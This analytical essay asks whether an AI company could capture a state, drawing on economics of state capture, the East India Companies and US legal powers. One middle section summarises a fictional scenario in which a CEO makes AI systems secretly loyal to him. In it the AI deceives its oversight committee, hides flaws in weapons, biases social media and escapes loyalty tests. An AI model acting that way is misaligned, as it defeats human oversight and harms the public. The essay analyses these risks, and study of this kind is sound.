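The tax offices, courts, army and embassies would all keep working if a company controlled the people at the top of a government, and most of the population might not notice a change. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales notes that the largest corporations lack only the power to wage war and the legal power to detain people. He adds that many would argue corporations can exercise even those powers by proxy in some settings.

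This arrangement would be convenient but somewhat insecure, because the company's power would depend on people in office who might die, lose an election or change their minds. The company would also have to keep the arrangement secret, or at least deniable, because officials who obey the president might not obey a company that gives the president his orders.

### What economists mean by state capture

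The term "state capture" comes from studies of the former Soviet bloc. *Seize the state, seize the day*, by Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, found that some firms there had shaped the rules of the new market economies to their own advantage. *State Capture in Transition*, in which Hellman and Kaufmann later explained the concept to a South African commission of inquiry, distinguishes it from administrative corruption. Whatever the size of the bribe, administrative corruption means paying an official to bend an existing law, while state capture means paying politicians or officials to write the law the firm wants.

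A 1999 survey of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries measured state capture. Managers reported whether private payments to parliaments, ministries, courts, central banks or parties had affected their business, and the survey also identified the firms that made such payments. In countries with a lot of capture, the paying firms grew more than twice as fast as other firms and were more than five times as likely to report that their property had become more secure. But firms as a whole grew less than half as fast there as in countries with little capture. The survey does not prove that capture caused these differences, since a fast-growing firm also has more money for bribes.

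Capture does not have to involve a crime. Hellman and Kaufmann point out that politicians decide what is legal, including the rules on lobbying and campaign donations, so a captured legislature can legalise the means of capturing it. International IDEA's *State capture* (2025) defines capture without mentioning bribery, as any influence or control over state institutions that makes them use public power for the captors' private interests at the public's expense.

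These definitions cover much less than the captured state of the AI scenarios. A firm that writes its own tariff law has captured a small part of the state, but it has no say over who commands the army. Zingales suggests that partial capture might grow through a "Medici vicious circle", named after the family that ruled Florence, in which a firm uses money to get political power and then uses that power to make more money. A firm with greater market power has more to spend on politics and more reason to fear politicians, who might seize its profits. A company with sole control of superhuman AI would be an extreme case of both.

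The circle can be broken, and Zingales lists independent prosecutors and judges, the media market and campaign finance law among the factors that determine how far it goes. In the United States, Congress banned corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907 and strengthened antitrust law in 1914, but aggressive enforcement came only in the later part of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. Reform at that pace would be far too slow for an intelligence explosion. A reply to Zingales from AIER, an American economic research institute, objects that he overlooks the opposite danger, a government that takes de facto control of corporations.

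### Kastner's scenario, from July 2027

The most detailed story of an AI company capturing a state is the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which Alex Kastner wrote in October 2025. It uses the setting of the group's earlier AI 2027 scenario, in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research.

Kastner assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend. He also assumes that checking what goals a system actually has remains difficult, so nobody catches the plot. Finally, he assumes that one company and one country have a commanding lead, and that the head of that company is hungry for power and takes the opportunity to seize it.

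In July 2027, OpenBrain is running hundreds of thousands of AI programmers, all better than any human. The chief executive expects superintelligence soon and thinks the government will panic when it realizes this. It might nationalize the company, regulate it out of existence or use the AI for its own political ends. He wants a good future for humanity and also likes being in control, so he is determined not to let officials push him aside. In August, he has the company's AI systems secretly trained to be loyal to him, but puts off deciding whether to use them.

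The government intervenes within months. The president creates a committee of officials and company representatives that votes on OpenBrain's decisions, and the chief executive loses his special access to the company's systems. This is close to soft nationalization, and it would probably have worked if the AI had been honest. But the model the committee supervises, Agent-4, serves one of its members. When other members consider taking more power, Agent-4 exaggerates the risks to dissuade them. It also makes sure that its successor, Agent-5, is loyal to the same person.

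In early 2028, OpenBrain's American rivals are still three to six months behind, close enough to obstruct it. Agent-5 and the committee it advises persuade the government to combine the country's compute in a single project to stay ahead of China. The president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct private industry for national defence, to effectively shut down the rival projects. The rivals' chief executives suspect a hidden loyalty and get permission to test for one, but their weaker systems find nothing, and officials attribute their remaining doubts to envy.

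By late 2028, Agent-5 runs robot factories and advises almost every ambitious person. The military is reluctant to rely on Agent-5 directly, so it asks Agent-5 to design simpler AI systems for autonomous weapons, and Agent-5 hides flaws in these systems. Agent-5 also runs or writes the software behind most social media, where it slightly favours good news about the chief executive. One of his allies wins the presidential election and makes him a special adviser. The chief executive gradually replaces the president's other advisers with his own people, until he resembles a shogun, a military ruler who governed Japan while an emperor kept the throne. Chinese diplomats negotiate with him over how to divide the earth and space, and the two presidents then meet to shake hands on the deal.

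The chief executive could have used the flawed weapons to stage a coup, but Kastner thinks that would cause needless turmoil and resistance. Nearly every public step in the story is a normal act of government, such as an executive order, the use of an emergency power, an election or an appointment. The state removes OpenBrain's competitors, whereas a company acting alone would have to use sabotage or force. The chief executive, rather than the company, gains a state's power, because he has deceived OpenBrain's own staff and overseers as thoroughly as he has deceived the president.

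### How convincing the scenario is

Kastner admits a tension between assuming that alignment works and assuming that nobody can check an AI's goals. If the goals are hidden, it is unclear how developers could know that alignment had worked. He says that people at frontier AI companies commonly hold both views, but that safety researchers tend to be more pessimistic about alignment, and that the assumption that it works "might very well be false". The two assumptions could both be true if the training happened to work, but neither the chief executive nor anyone else could then confirm that the AI had the goals he tried to give it.

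This is dangerous for the chief executive. Kastner points out that an AI loyal to him and an AI exploiting him until it can turn on him would look "basically identical from the outside". Both would flatter him, promote his allies and disarm his rivals, so he could not tell from its successes which kind he had. Kastner hopes this uncertainty will deter people from attempting such a plot, much as Filan suggested to Davidson. One reader of the scenario argued that a model with a loyalty to hide has a reason to become good at deceiving its overseers, and could hide other goals in the same way. Giving the AI a secret loyalty might therefore make it less trustworthy to the plotter.

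Another reader doubted that slight bias on social media and a few well-timed acts of sabotage could change who governs the United States. He guessed that they would multiply the chief executive's odds of becoming dictator by ten at most. That would raise a one-in-a-thousand chance to only about one in a hundred, but a one-in-ten chance to just over one in two. The reader thought the starting chance was small. He compared Agent-5's influence to TikTok's, and doubted that TikTok could ever have put a pro-Chinese candidate in power without the losing side noticing that something was wrong.

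Kastner replied that Agent-5 could tailor its influence to each person and coordinate those efforts, and that the chief executive already has wealth and prestige. The reader then learned that AI 2027 rates Agent-5 as far beyond any human politician, and agreed that such an AI would probably succeed. The reader's objection still applies to a weaker AI. A third participant saw good evidence that AI can nudge large groups of people, but none that it can get a particular person to do a particular thing.

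The story depends less on mass persuasion than this exchange suggests. Before the election, the government has already closed the rival projects and started using Agent-5's weapon designs. To achieve this, Agent-5 only had to convince a few officials that the country must beat China, which many of them already believed. But if the chief executive's ally lost the election, the chief executive would face a president who owed him nothing, and he might need the coup after all.

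The assumption of a large lead is harder to defend now, because no model in recent years has kept the lead for long. Commenters on the AI Futures Project post asked for a version with two or three companies of roughly equal capability, and for one in which the company's leaders know about the loyalty. Kastner thinks a government that took the danger seriously could prevent secret loyalties, and that this would be easier than preventing AI from developing bad goals by accident. Assuming AI itself does not take over, his colleagues put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 per cent.

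### Dependence and the promise of a job

A company could also gain a hold over the state without anyone planning it. Zingales describes a buyer who orders a custom-made machine. The buyer can choose among many manufacturers before signing, but switching becomes expensive once one of them has started work. Because no contract covers every eventuality, the two then have to bargain over whatever it leaves out. Who gets the better deal depends partly on how much each would lose from a delay.

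A tax authority that had spent years fitting its records and procedures around one company's AI would be in the same position as that buyer. It might pay too much, a common problem in government purchasing. Its dependence becomes a political problem when ministers drop a law because they fear how the supplier would respond, or because the supplier's collapse would stop pension payments. The company would not have to threaten anyone, and officials might honestly believe they were protecting the public.

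The US government has not yet faced a severe form of this choice. The Anthropic models it restricted in June 2026 were three days old, so nobody had had time to become dependent on them. If a ministry had used one company's model for five years, switching to a rival's could take years, even if the rival's model were just as good.

Companies can also influence officials with the unspoken promise of a future job. Zingales thinks firms often rely on this because cash bribes are illegal and fairly rare in countries like the United States. How well the promise works depends on the firm's prospects. He writes that during the financial crisis, a job at Citigroup was not much of an inducement because people doubted the bank would survive, while JP Morgan's staying power made it a credible employer. An AI company that officials expected to dominate the economy could make this promise more credibly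 than any other firm.

Staff also move from AI companies into government. A government needs people who understand frontier AI to supervise it, and many of them learned what they know at the companies. Former employees may be the toughest regulators because they know where to look for problems, or they may share the company's assumptions without realising it. Zingales gives a reason to worry about career incentives, but he does not measure how often they change a decision.

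### Money in the 2026 elections

Campaign spending is easier to measure. Most of it goes through super PACs, American political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on federal races. Leading the Future, a network whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, supports light national rules for AI and opposes differing state laws. It had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A rival group, Public First Action, favours stronger safeguards and has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that the companies say they are independent of these groups.

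UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* gives CNBC's count of the spending on federal candidates that the two sides had reported by October 20.

| Side | Primaries | General election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | about $26 million | about $8 million |
| Groups for stronger safeguards | $32.1 million | $6.9 million |

These figures add up to $73 million, but CNBC's total is about $78.5 million, so the list is probably incomplete. Even the larger sum is tiny for the industry. At its October pace, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight and a half hours.

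The spending achieved less than the donors might have hoped. In New York's 12th district, Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million to oppose Alex Bores, the author of a state AI safety law, and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by four points. Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI regulation, Fortune (2026) reports, so neither side's spending changed the winner's policy.

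Figures from Rep. Ted Lieu's office show that 25 of the first 28 candidates Leading the Future backed won their primaries. But a group that picks likely winners will have a good record whether or not its money helps. The general election was a better test, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Graham, a Senate candidate, and two House candidates with more than $500,000 in support all lost. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the two largest networks put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, once they saw how much voters disliked data centres.

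The groups' spending may have its main effect on sitting members of Congress, which election results don't show. A member who sees $8 million spent in a colleague's district may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and nobody will record that decision. The groups' advertisements usually avoid the subject of AI, according to The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives*, which suggests that they aren't meant to change voters' minds about it. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to President Trump's super PAC, a direct route to the person who would have to order any seizure of an AI company.

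So far, though, much of this money has gone to opposing sides. Hellman and Kaufmann found less capture in countries with more civil liberties, and concluded that competition for political influence is one of the best defences against it. If they are right, two rival networks are safer than one, even if both are unpleasant. Removing OpenBrain's competitors, as happens in Kastner's scenario, would therefore have a political effect as well as a technical one, because nobody would be left who was rich enough to fund the other side.

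### Whether AI can out-persuade people

A company might not need donations if its AI could change people's minds by talking to them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this, from four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political attitudes, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

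The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Most later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
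|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 12.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to human speed and limited its messages to human length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and 12 with them. Persuasion followed the number of claims more closely than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

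In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers who had worked for a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's 12.9-point shift in political attitudes had shrunk to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' shift was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A two-point shift could still decide a close election if it carried over into votes, but the experiments did not measure votes, and the participants had volunteered for paid surveys. Giving 150 million voters one 14-minute conversation each would take around 19,000 people working full time for a year, while AI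 could do it easily if the voters were willing to talk.

Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore see a danger in the companies that supply persuasive AI as well as in the campaigns that use it. Even if every campaign had equal access to the best model, its developer could still decide which positions the model would argue for. Researchers and rivals could expose a crude bias by asking the model the same questions many times, but a small bias that varied from user to user would be harder to prove.

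These results support Kastner's claim that AI can move opinion more than skilled people can. They do not settle whether AI could steer a president's decision when his own power depended on it. A president would have weeks to think about it and advisers who wanted him to do the opposite, though in Kastner's story the advisers are also consulting Agent-5.

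## What the Dutch and English East India Companies show

Some companies have already openly held the powers of a state. The Dutch and English East India Companies had shareholders, directors and dividends like other firms, but they also collected taxes, ran courts, signed treaties and fought wars. Historians call them company-states. The English company lasted 274 years, longer than most states, according to Swati Srivastava's *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022). Writers who warn about AI companies often cite the English company as a precedent. How good a precedent it is depends on whom it ruled, where its powers came from and how it lost them.

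### Powers granted by charter

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company on 31 December 1600 and gave it the exclusive right to English trade with Asia. In 1602, the Dutch pooled their resources in the Vereenigde Oost-Indische Compagnie (VOC), which held a monopoly on Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026) describes the VOC as a creation of the States-General, the Dutch governing assembly, which wanted to strengthen the young republic against Portugal and England. The monopolies were also meant to attract investors, who wanted some assurance of a return before they paid for long, expensive and risky voyages.

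A ship took about five months to reach Asia, so no European government could direct a war or a negotiation there. In *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), Andrew Phillips and Jason Sharman explain company-states as a way around this problem. Rulers lent companies some of their powers so that the companies could pursue distant trade and conquest "without direct government finance or control" (quoted in Srivastava). Where European courts had no reach, the companies set up their own legal systems, minted money and made treaties with local rulers.

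The English Company received its main powers in stages.

| Year | What the Crown granted |
|---|---|
| 1600 | Trade with the East Indies and the licensing of other traders; laws and penalties, as long as they did not conflict with English law; war, using the Crown's ships |
| 1661 | Warships and soldiers of its own, under commanders it chose; peace treaties with non-Christian powers |
| 1669 | Bombay, with full "Dominion, and Sovereignty" over the port and island |
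| 1677 | Coinage |

The English East India Company's first charter, granted in 1600, let it make laws, punish people and wage war. A popular version of the story leaves these powers out. The political scientist Allison Stanger opens an essay, reposted as The Jackpot's *The AI Raj*, by describing the charter as a permit to set up trading posts, negotiate with local rulers and defend commercial interests, and "Nothing more." For most of the seventeenth century, the Company did not have to exceed its licence to gain power, because the Crown kept widening it. A government today may likewise keep granting powers to a company it finds useful, without ever losing a confrontation with it.

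Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that neither Crown nor Parliament could simply revoke the English East India Company's powers once they were granted, and that these powers carried no duty of service to either. He describes the Company as having a "dual personality", as a subject in England and a supreme ruler abroad. Historians call this layered sovereignty, meaning that several bodies held overlapping powers and nobody had settled how they ranked. Stern thinks philosophers such as Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes, who insisted that sovereignty could not be divided, were proposing a cure for the disorder around them rather than describing how governments worked. The modern idea that a sovereign has no one above it became general practice only later, partly because of the trouble the Company caused.

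### From trading posts to the revenues of Bengal

In 1682 the English East India Company sued Thomas Sandys, an unlicensed trader whose ship the Admiralty had stopped on the Thames. His lawyers objected that the Company's powers made it "a sort of republic for the management of trade". The court ruled for the Company, reasoning that power over trade, war and peace belonged to the king and the Company only borrowed it. The court also cited the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius for the view that long possession would "in time give a right". Ninety years later the Company's directors were making much the same argument about long possession.

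The English company's directors wanted revenue from taxes as well as profit from trade. In 1689 they wrote to their council in Bombay that revenue "must make us a nation in India", and that without it they were only a group of traders whom any local power could stop. Two years later they held up the VOC as a model because it paid for its forts and soldiers out of local taxes. They still needed permission from the Mughal emperor, who ruled much of India, but they turned this to their advantage by telling their staff to obtain Mughal grants in the name of the Company, not the English nation, so that England would have no claim to govern under those grants.

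The English East India Company eventually got its revenue in Bengal. It had a trading post in Calcutta by 1690 and received a Mughal trade licence in 1717. A decade later, Bengal supplied 70 per cent of its trade. In 1756 the nawab, Bengal's ruler, attacked the Company's fort in Calcutta with French help. Robert Clive recaptured the city for the Company in January 1757 and defeated the nawab at Plassey that June. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* attributes the Company's control of the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa to Plassey and a second victory, at Buxar in 1764. The Mughal emperor formally granted the Company the right to collect those revenues, the *diwani*, in 1765.

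For a few years the Company ruled Bengal through a captured state, much as the chief executive in Kastner's scenario rules the United States. In 1763 it agreed with the VOC to restore Mir Jafar as nawab while it kept practical control. Clive told the directors that all the revenue would be theirs. He wanted to keep the nawab's title because other Europeans might refuse to deal with the Company as Bengal's ruler, which would cost it money. By 1765 he was writing that the Company must become the nawabs "in Fact, if not in Name", and perhaps without any disguise. In 1769 he told Parliament that the Company was sovereign there. The disguise was useful mainly for dealing with outsiders, and Clive dropped it once the Company had the taxes.

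Popular accounts of the Company's strength vary. DT Next's *How the world’s most powerful company was dismantled*, a reprint of a 2026 essay by the historian William Dalrymple, gives it about 200,000 soldiers by 1803, and Mukunda gives it 260,000. Srivastava says only that its forces were larger than England's by 1800. Clive's figures for 1769 were 50,000 soldiers, between five and six million pounds a year and 20 million subjects. He had led the conquest and was trying to impress Parliament, so his figures may be too high. Srivastava says the Company began taxing 10 million Bengalis in 1765, which was still twice the population of England.

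The Company won a tax base in Bengal with modest forces, while the Mughal empire was breaking up, and then used the taxes to pay for a much larger army. In 1765 Clive was asking for enough recruits to bring three European regiments up to a thousand men each. The Company used force to gain wealth and wealth to build up its force, whereas the economic and military scenarios for AI companies treat the two as separate routes to power.

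### How a privilege became a right

Srivastava wanted to know whether the Company's leaders thought of their power as borrowed or as their own. She used the records of all 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. The word "sovereignty" was not yet in regular use, so she also looked for claims about "rights". She then counted how often the Company's sovereignty came up as an item of business between 1750 and 1775.

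The directors discussed the Company's sovereignty most when someone disputed it. Mentions rose around peace agreements with the French and the Dutch, rose again after the grant of the *diwani*, and peaked in 1773, when Parliament passed an act to regulate the Company. In 1698 the directors had asked Parliament to protect their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but in the 1770s they wrote only of rights. Srivastava concludes that conquest led the Company to see a delegated privilege as its own inherent right. She argues that "war awakens sovereigns" because wars end in negotiations, and in each negotiation the Company had to declare what it ruled and by what authority, until its leaders no longer thought of London as the source of that authority.

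By 1769 even the Crown needed the English Company's consent in India. The Crown asked for the commander of a royal ship to have a vote in the Company's councils there. The directors refused him a vote on war and peace, and let him join deliberations on those subjects only when the king's forces were involved.

The petitions alone would be weak evidence for such a large change, because people about to lose something valuable tend to call it their right, and Srivastava grants that the directors still based their case on the charter. Company officials' statements about India are more convincing. Warren Hastings, the Company's governor-general, maintained that his authority over the city of Benares came from the law and custom of the Mughal empire, not from an act of Parliament. Burke, who led the prosecution at Hastings's trial in Parliament, replied that Hastings was claiming "the very power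 of that sovereign who calls him to account."

### Defying Parliament, and losing

For a time, the Company came close to being a de facto sovereign in India. In June 1782 Parliament called on the directors to dismiss Hastings for imprisoning the raja of Benares. They agreed in August but reversed their decision in October, after Hastings had gained ground in a war against the Marathas. They said nobody should weaken his authority at such a critical moment. The directors could not fully control Hastings either. They had told him to stay out of disputes between Indian powers, but he intervened in one in Delhi, arguing that the captive Mughal emperor was too weak to count as a power.

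Parliament regained control slowly, and it made most progress when the Company needed money. In 1767 the Company agreed to pay the state £400,000 a year, which let both sides avoid deciding who owned Bengal's revenues. Within a few years corruption, wars and the loss of its American tea trade to Dutch smugglers had left it unable to pay. In 1773 Lord North's government offered a rescue of £1.5 million, and Parliament used the occasion to regulate the Company and install a governor-general. The India Act of 1784 put six commissioners over the Company and forbade further conquest. Hastings was tried from 1788 to 1795 and acquitted, but the trial established that Company officials had to answer to Parliament. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813, and in 1833 the Company stopped trading and became purely an administrator. The British government took over India in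 1858, after a great rebellion, and the Company was dissolved in 1874. The VOC declined throughout the eighteenth century and was effectively bankrupt when the Dutch state nationalized it in 1795.

Scholars give different reasons for the end of company-states. Phillips and Sharman argue that states had come to presume that the powers of government belonged only to them, and that company-states no longer did anything states could not do themselves. Marcuzzi and Terzi add that the rising cost of governing eventually reduced the profits of trade. Srivastava argues that misrule and expense do not fully explain the change, because Parliament also faced a rival that claimed sovereignty for itself.

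These explanations are compatible, but the timing suggests that money mattered more. Clive claimed sovereignty in front of Parliament in 1769, but Parliament imposed serious conditions only when the Company needed a rescue four years later. Even then, North avoided the question of who owned Bengal, and he left the trade monopoly alone because it was the main way of getting Indian wealth to Britain. A company that never ran out of money would not have given him the opportunity to impose conditions, and the superhuman AI in the economic scenarios would make its owner that kind of company.

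### Where the analogy with AI fails

*The Invisible Charter*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, compares the Company's path from trade to government with what AI laboratories do in countries that cannot inspect, copy or do without their models. It describes a "Dependency Erosion Pipeline", in which technical reliance gives the laboratory power to set norms and the country eventually loses control over its own thinking. Stanger applies the comparison to the United States. Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarizes her as arguing that the Company's gradual colonization of India resembles the way DOGE, the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk briefly led, spread rapidly through the federal government. In a later essay, quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), she writes that private power today "is assuming public functions on the same model".

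*The Invisible Charter* fits the history better, because the country that lost its independence to the English East India Company was Bengal, not Britain. The Company always remained subject to the British state. For much of the eighteenth century it ran its affairs from a London office five windows wide, with as few as 35 staff, according to DT Next, and a handful of constables could have closed it. Its history therefore offers no precedent for an AI company overpowering Washington, but a fairly close one for an AI company dominating a weaker foreign country. Even then, the Company took Bengal with soldiers and collected its taxes, while an AI company would have only its software as leverage.

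Stanger's example is weaker, because a president gave Musk his position at DOGE and could take it away. Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025) point out in *Oligarchic sovereignty* that the colonial companies kept their own armies, while today's technology owners use the state to get what they want. Some of these owners would like territory of their own. In 2021 the governor of Nevada proposed to let technology companies that bought at least 78 square miles and invested $1 billion set up their own taxes, schools and courts. Although such a grant was routine in 1669, public anger soon led him to withdraw the plan.

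Distance protected the Company in a way that no AI company could copy. It took ten months to send a question from London and get an answer from India, long enough for a war to start and end. But distance also protected Britain. In the early nineteenth century Parliament complained that, if the Company's wealth had not been so remote, its existence would have endangered "the stability of the state". A company with comparable power at home would be easier for the state to reach but also more dangerous to it.

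Marcuzzi and Terzi make the most careful comparison with the East India companies, though their subject is SpaceX rather than an AI company. SpaceX carried less than 10 per cent of the mass that the world sent into orbit in 2014 and nearly 80 per cent in 2025. The US government relies on it for military satellites and crewed flights, and hesitates to restrain it because doing so might help China. When Donald Trump threatened to cancel Elon Musk's contracts in 2025, Musk threatened to retire the capsule that takes American astronauts to the International Space Station. Marcuzzi and Terzi concede that space has no population to conquer or tax, but argue that monopoly, weak law, rivalry between states and states' dependence on companies build up corporate power even without one. They suggest that the same forces could increase the power of AI companies.

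However, SpaceX resembles the Company more closely than any AI laboratory does. Marcuzzi and Terzi put its lead at about ten years, and it operates in space, which no state owns. No AI company has a lead nearly as long, and all of them work under ordinary national law.

### What carries over

States still delegate tasks because a private firm can do them sooner or more cheaply, and each delegation makes the next one easier to justify. Modern governments have one important advantage over the Crown, which granted lasting rights, because they mostly buy services under contracts that expire. Marcuzzi and Terzi see the closest equivalent in the periodic renewal of the companies' charters, which gave the state a regular chance to demand concessions. Renewal gives a state little bargaining power, however, once it has no other supplier.

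Ignorance also limited London's control. When the directors had to cut the number of official posts in India after 1784, they admitted that they often could not find out what a post was worth, and left the first decisions to Hastings. A government supervising a frontier AI company has a similar problem with models that only the company has used. An intelligence explosion would make it much worse, because research would move so fast that the government's information would be out of date even without the long voyages that delayed news from India. If research ran at ten times today's pace, a ten-month official inquiry would report on systems more than eight years out of date by present standards.

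The Company also became too important to fail. It had lent so heavily to the state that Burke compared such companies to "fiscal departments of government", and in 1781 a former colonial governor, Thomas Pownall, equated its collapse with the ruin of the whole British Empire. Times Higher Education's *Era of gentlemanly capitalism secured jewel in the crown*, a review of a book by the historian H. V. Bowen, lists bondholders, sailors, shipbuilders and makers of copper, guns and woollens among the people whose incomes depended on it. Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments could make its suppliers similarly dependent, since they have to build for orders that only a solvent Anthropic can pay for. A rescue would let the government set terms, as Britain's did in 1773, but would also give it a reason to keep them mild.

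Finally, many of the legislators responsible for restraining the Company owned part of it. A parliamentary investigation in 1693 found that it had used its own shares to buy influence with members of Parliament and ministers. Estimates of the proportion of members who held its stock vary from nearly a quarter (Marcuzzi and Terzi, citing Dalrymple's 2019 book) to around 40 per cent (Dalrymple's 2026 essay). *Investment and Empire in the Later Eighteenth Century* (Bowen 1989) shows that the conquest of Bengal changed who owned the stock, which speculators and politicians then manipulated. Once a frontier AI company lists on the stock market, members of Congress can acquire the same kind of financial interest by investing their savings, in addition to whatever the industry spends on their campaigns.

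Members of Parliament who owned Company shares or had made fortunes in India did not form a disciplined party. *The East India Company and Religion, 1698-1858* counts about 45 members between 1784 and 1790 who had come home rich from India, and finds that they never acted together and had limited effect on Indian legislation. The Company itself had more effect. In 1783 the government introduced a bill to replace the Company's directors with a council appointed by ministers. The House of Lords rejected the bill and the government fell. A milder act in 1784 left the Company's charter intact, and passed only after the Company had agreed to it.

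## Why a state might stop the company first

The main objection to all the scenarios is that for months or years the company would be weak enough for its host state to stop it with a judge's order and a few dozen officers. The state would have a strong reason to use its police, courts and army against a rival. Distance from London protected the English East India Company, but a frontier AI company has most of its offices, staff, computers and money inside its host state.

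### What the state can see and reach

A state may be able to cut off a company's money even more easily than its data centres, because banks freeze accounts when a court orders them to. Anthropic spent nearly $70 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, so a company of its size that lost access to its accounts would soon be unable to pay its suppliers.

The state can also arrest or remove the people in charge. In April 1944, soldiers carried the chairman of Montgomery Ward, a large American retailer, out of his office after he refused to obey a wartime labour order. Soldiers could just as easily remove a chief executive whose power consists of software, unless that software could stop them from coming.

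A government would probably notice a large build-up, such as robot factories, in time to stop it, but might not notice a dangerous model. Anthropic sold shares on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, raising $81.3 billion according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), and listed companies must publish their accounts every quarter. Business partners can also spot problems. The government's concern about Fable 5 began with a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic computing power, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). But those researchers could test the model only because Anthropic had released it. Outsiders cannot test a model that a company keeps to itself, and the company's accounts would not show that the model had a secret loyalty.

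### The government's legal means

The US government has no general power to shut down an AI company, but it has several narrower powers, most of which Congress created for other purposes.

| Means | Legal basis | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Make a company put national defence contracts first |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Require a licence before foreigners can use a model, even inside the United States |
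| Supply-chain designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252; Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Keep a company's products out of military work, including contractors' work |
| Permits | Federal, state and local rules on land, power and pollution | Refuse or delay a new data centre |
| Antitrust | Sherman Act of 1890; Clayton Act of 1914 | Sue to block a merger, forbid unfair conduct or break up a company |
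| Seizure | A new act of Congress, with compensation | Take over the company's property |

Presidents have used the Defense Production Act for goods as varied as Covid supplies and baby formula. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention in the economy. How far the act reaches over AI is less clear. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, writes that it depends on what the government demands, and that the act's ambiguities help both sides. An order to sell the military the same model that everyone else buys would resemble past uses, but an order to remove the model's safety limits would not. The lawyer Joel Dodge says in WTOP News' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that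 no government has used the act to make a company produce something it considers unsafe.

Congress wrote the act to get companies to produce more, so it is a poor tool for stopping one. It lets a president allocate materials and facilities, and he could try to use that power to divert chips from a developer. Wilful violations carry a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for an AI company, and up to a year in prison, which its executives would take more seriously. The act also needs regular renewal, and *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports that it was due to expire in December 2026.

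Export controls are faster, and Congress has exempted most decisions about them from ordinary court review. They also cover "deemed exports", in which a foreigner inside the United States gets access to controlled technology, so the government can use them to bar foreign researchers from using their own employer's model. But they do not stop Americans from using it, so a company that could check its customers' nationality could keep selling to citizens. Nor would they apply to a small group of American executives who kept a model secret, because those executives would not be exporting anything.

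No American law requires a licence to train or run a frontier model. Under the executive order of June 2, 2026, companies can voluntarily let the government examine a model for 30 days, according to Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026). Permits for land and electricity can delay new data centres but rarely affect those already running.

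Antitrust cases are too slow for most of the scenarios. The government sued AT&T, the telephone monopoly, in 1974, and the company split up in 1984. It sued Microsoft in 1998 and won an order to break it up in 2000, but an appeals court overturned the order in 2001. Antitrust law also allows a company to gain a monopoly by having a better product, so the government would have to prove that the company had used unfair means, which it might not have done if it pulled ahead because its AI improved itself.

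### Truman and the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. Eight weeks later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to seize the mills. Congress had not authorised the seizure, and it had considered and rejected a similar power when it wrote the labour law of 1947.

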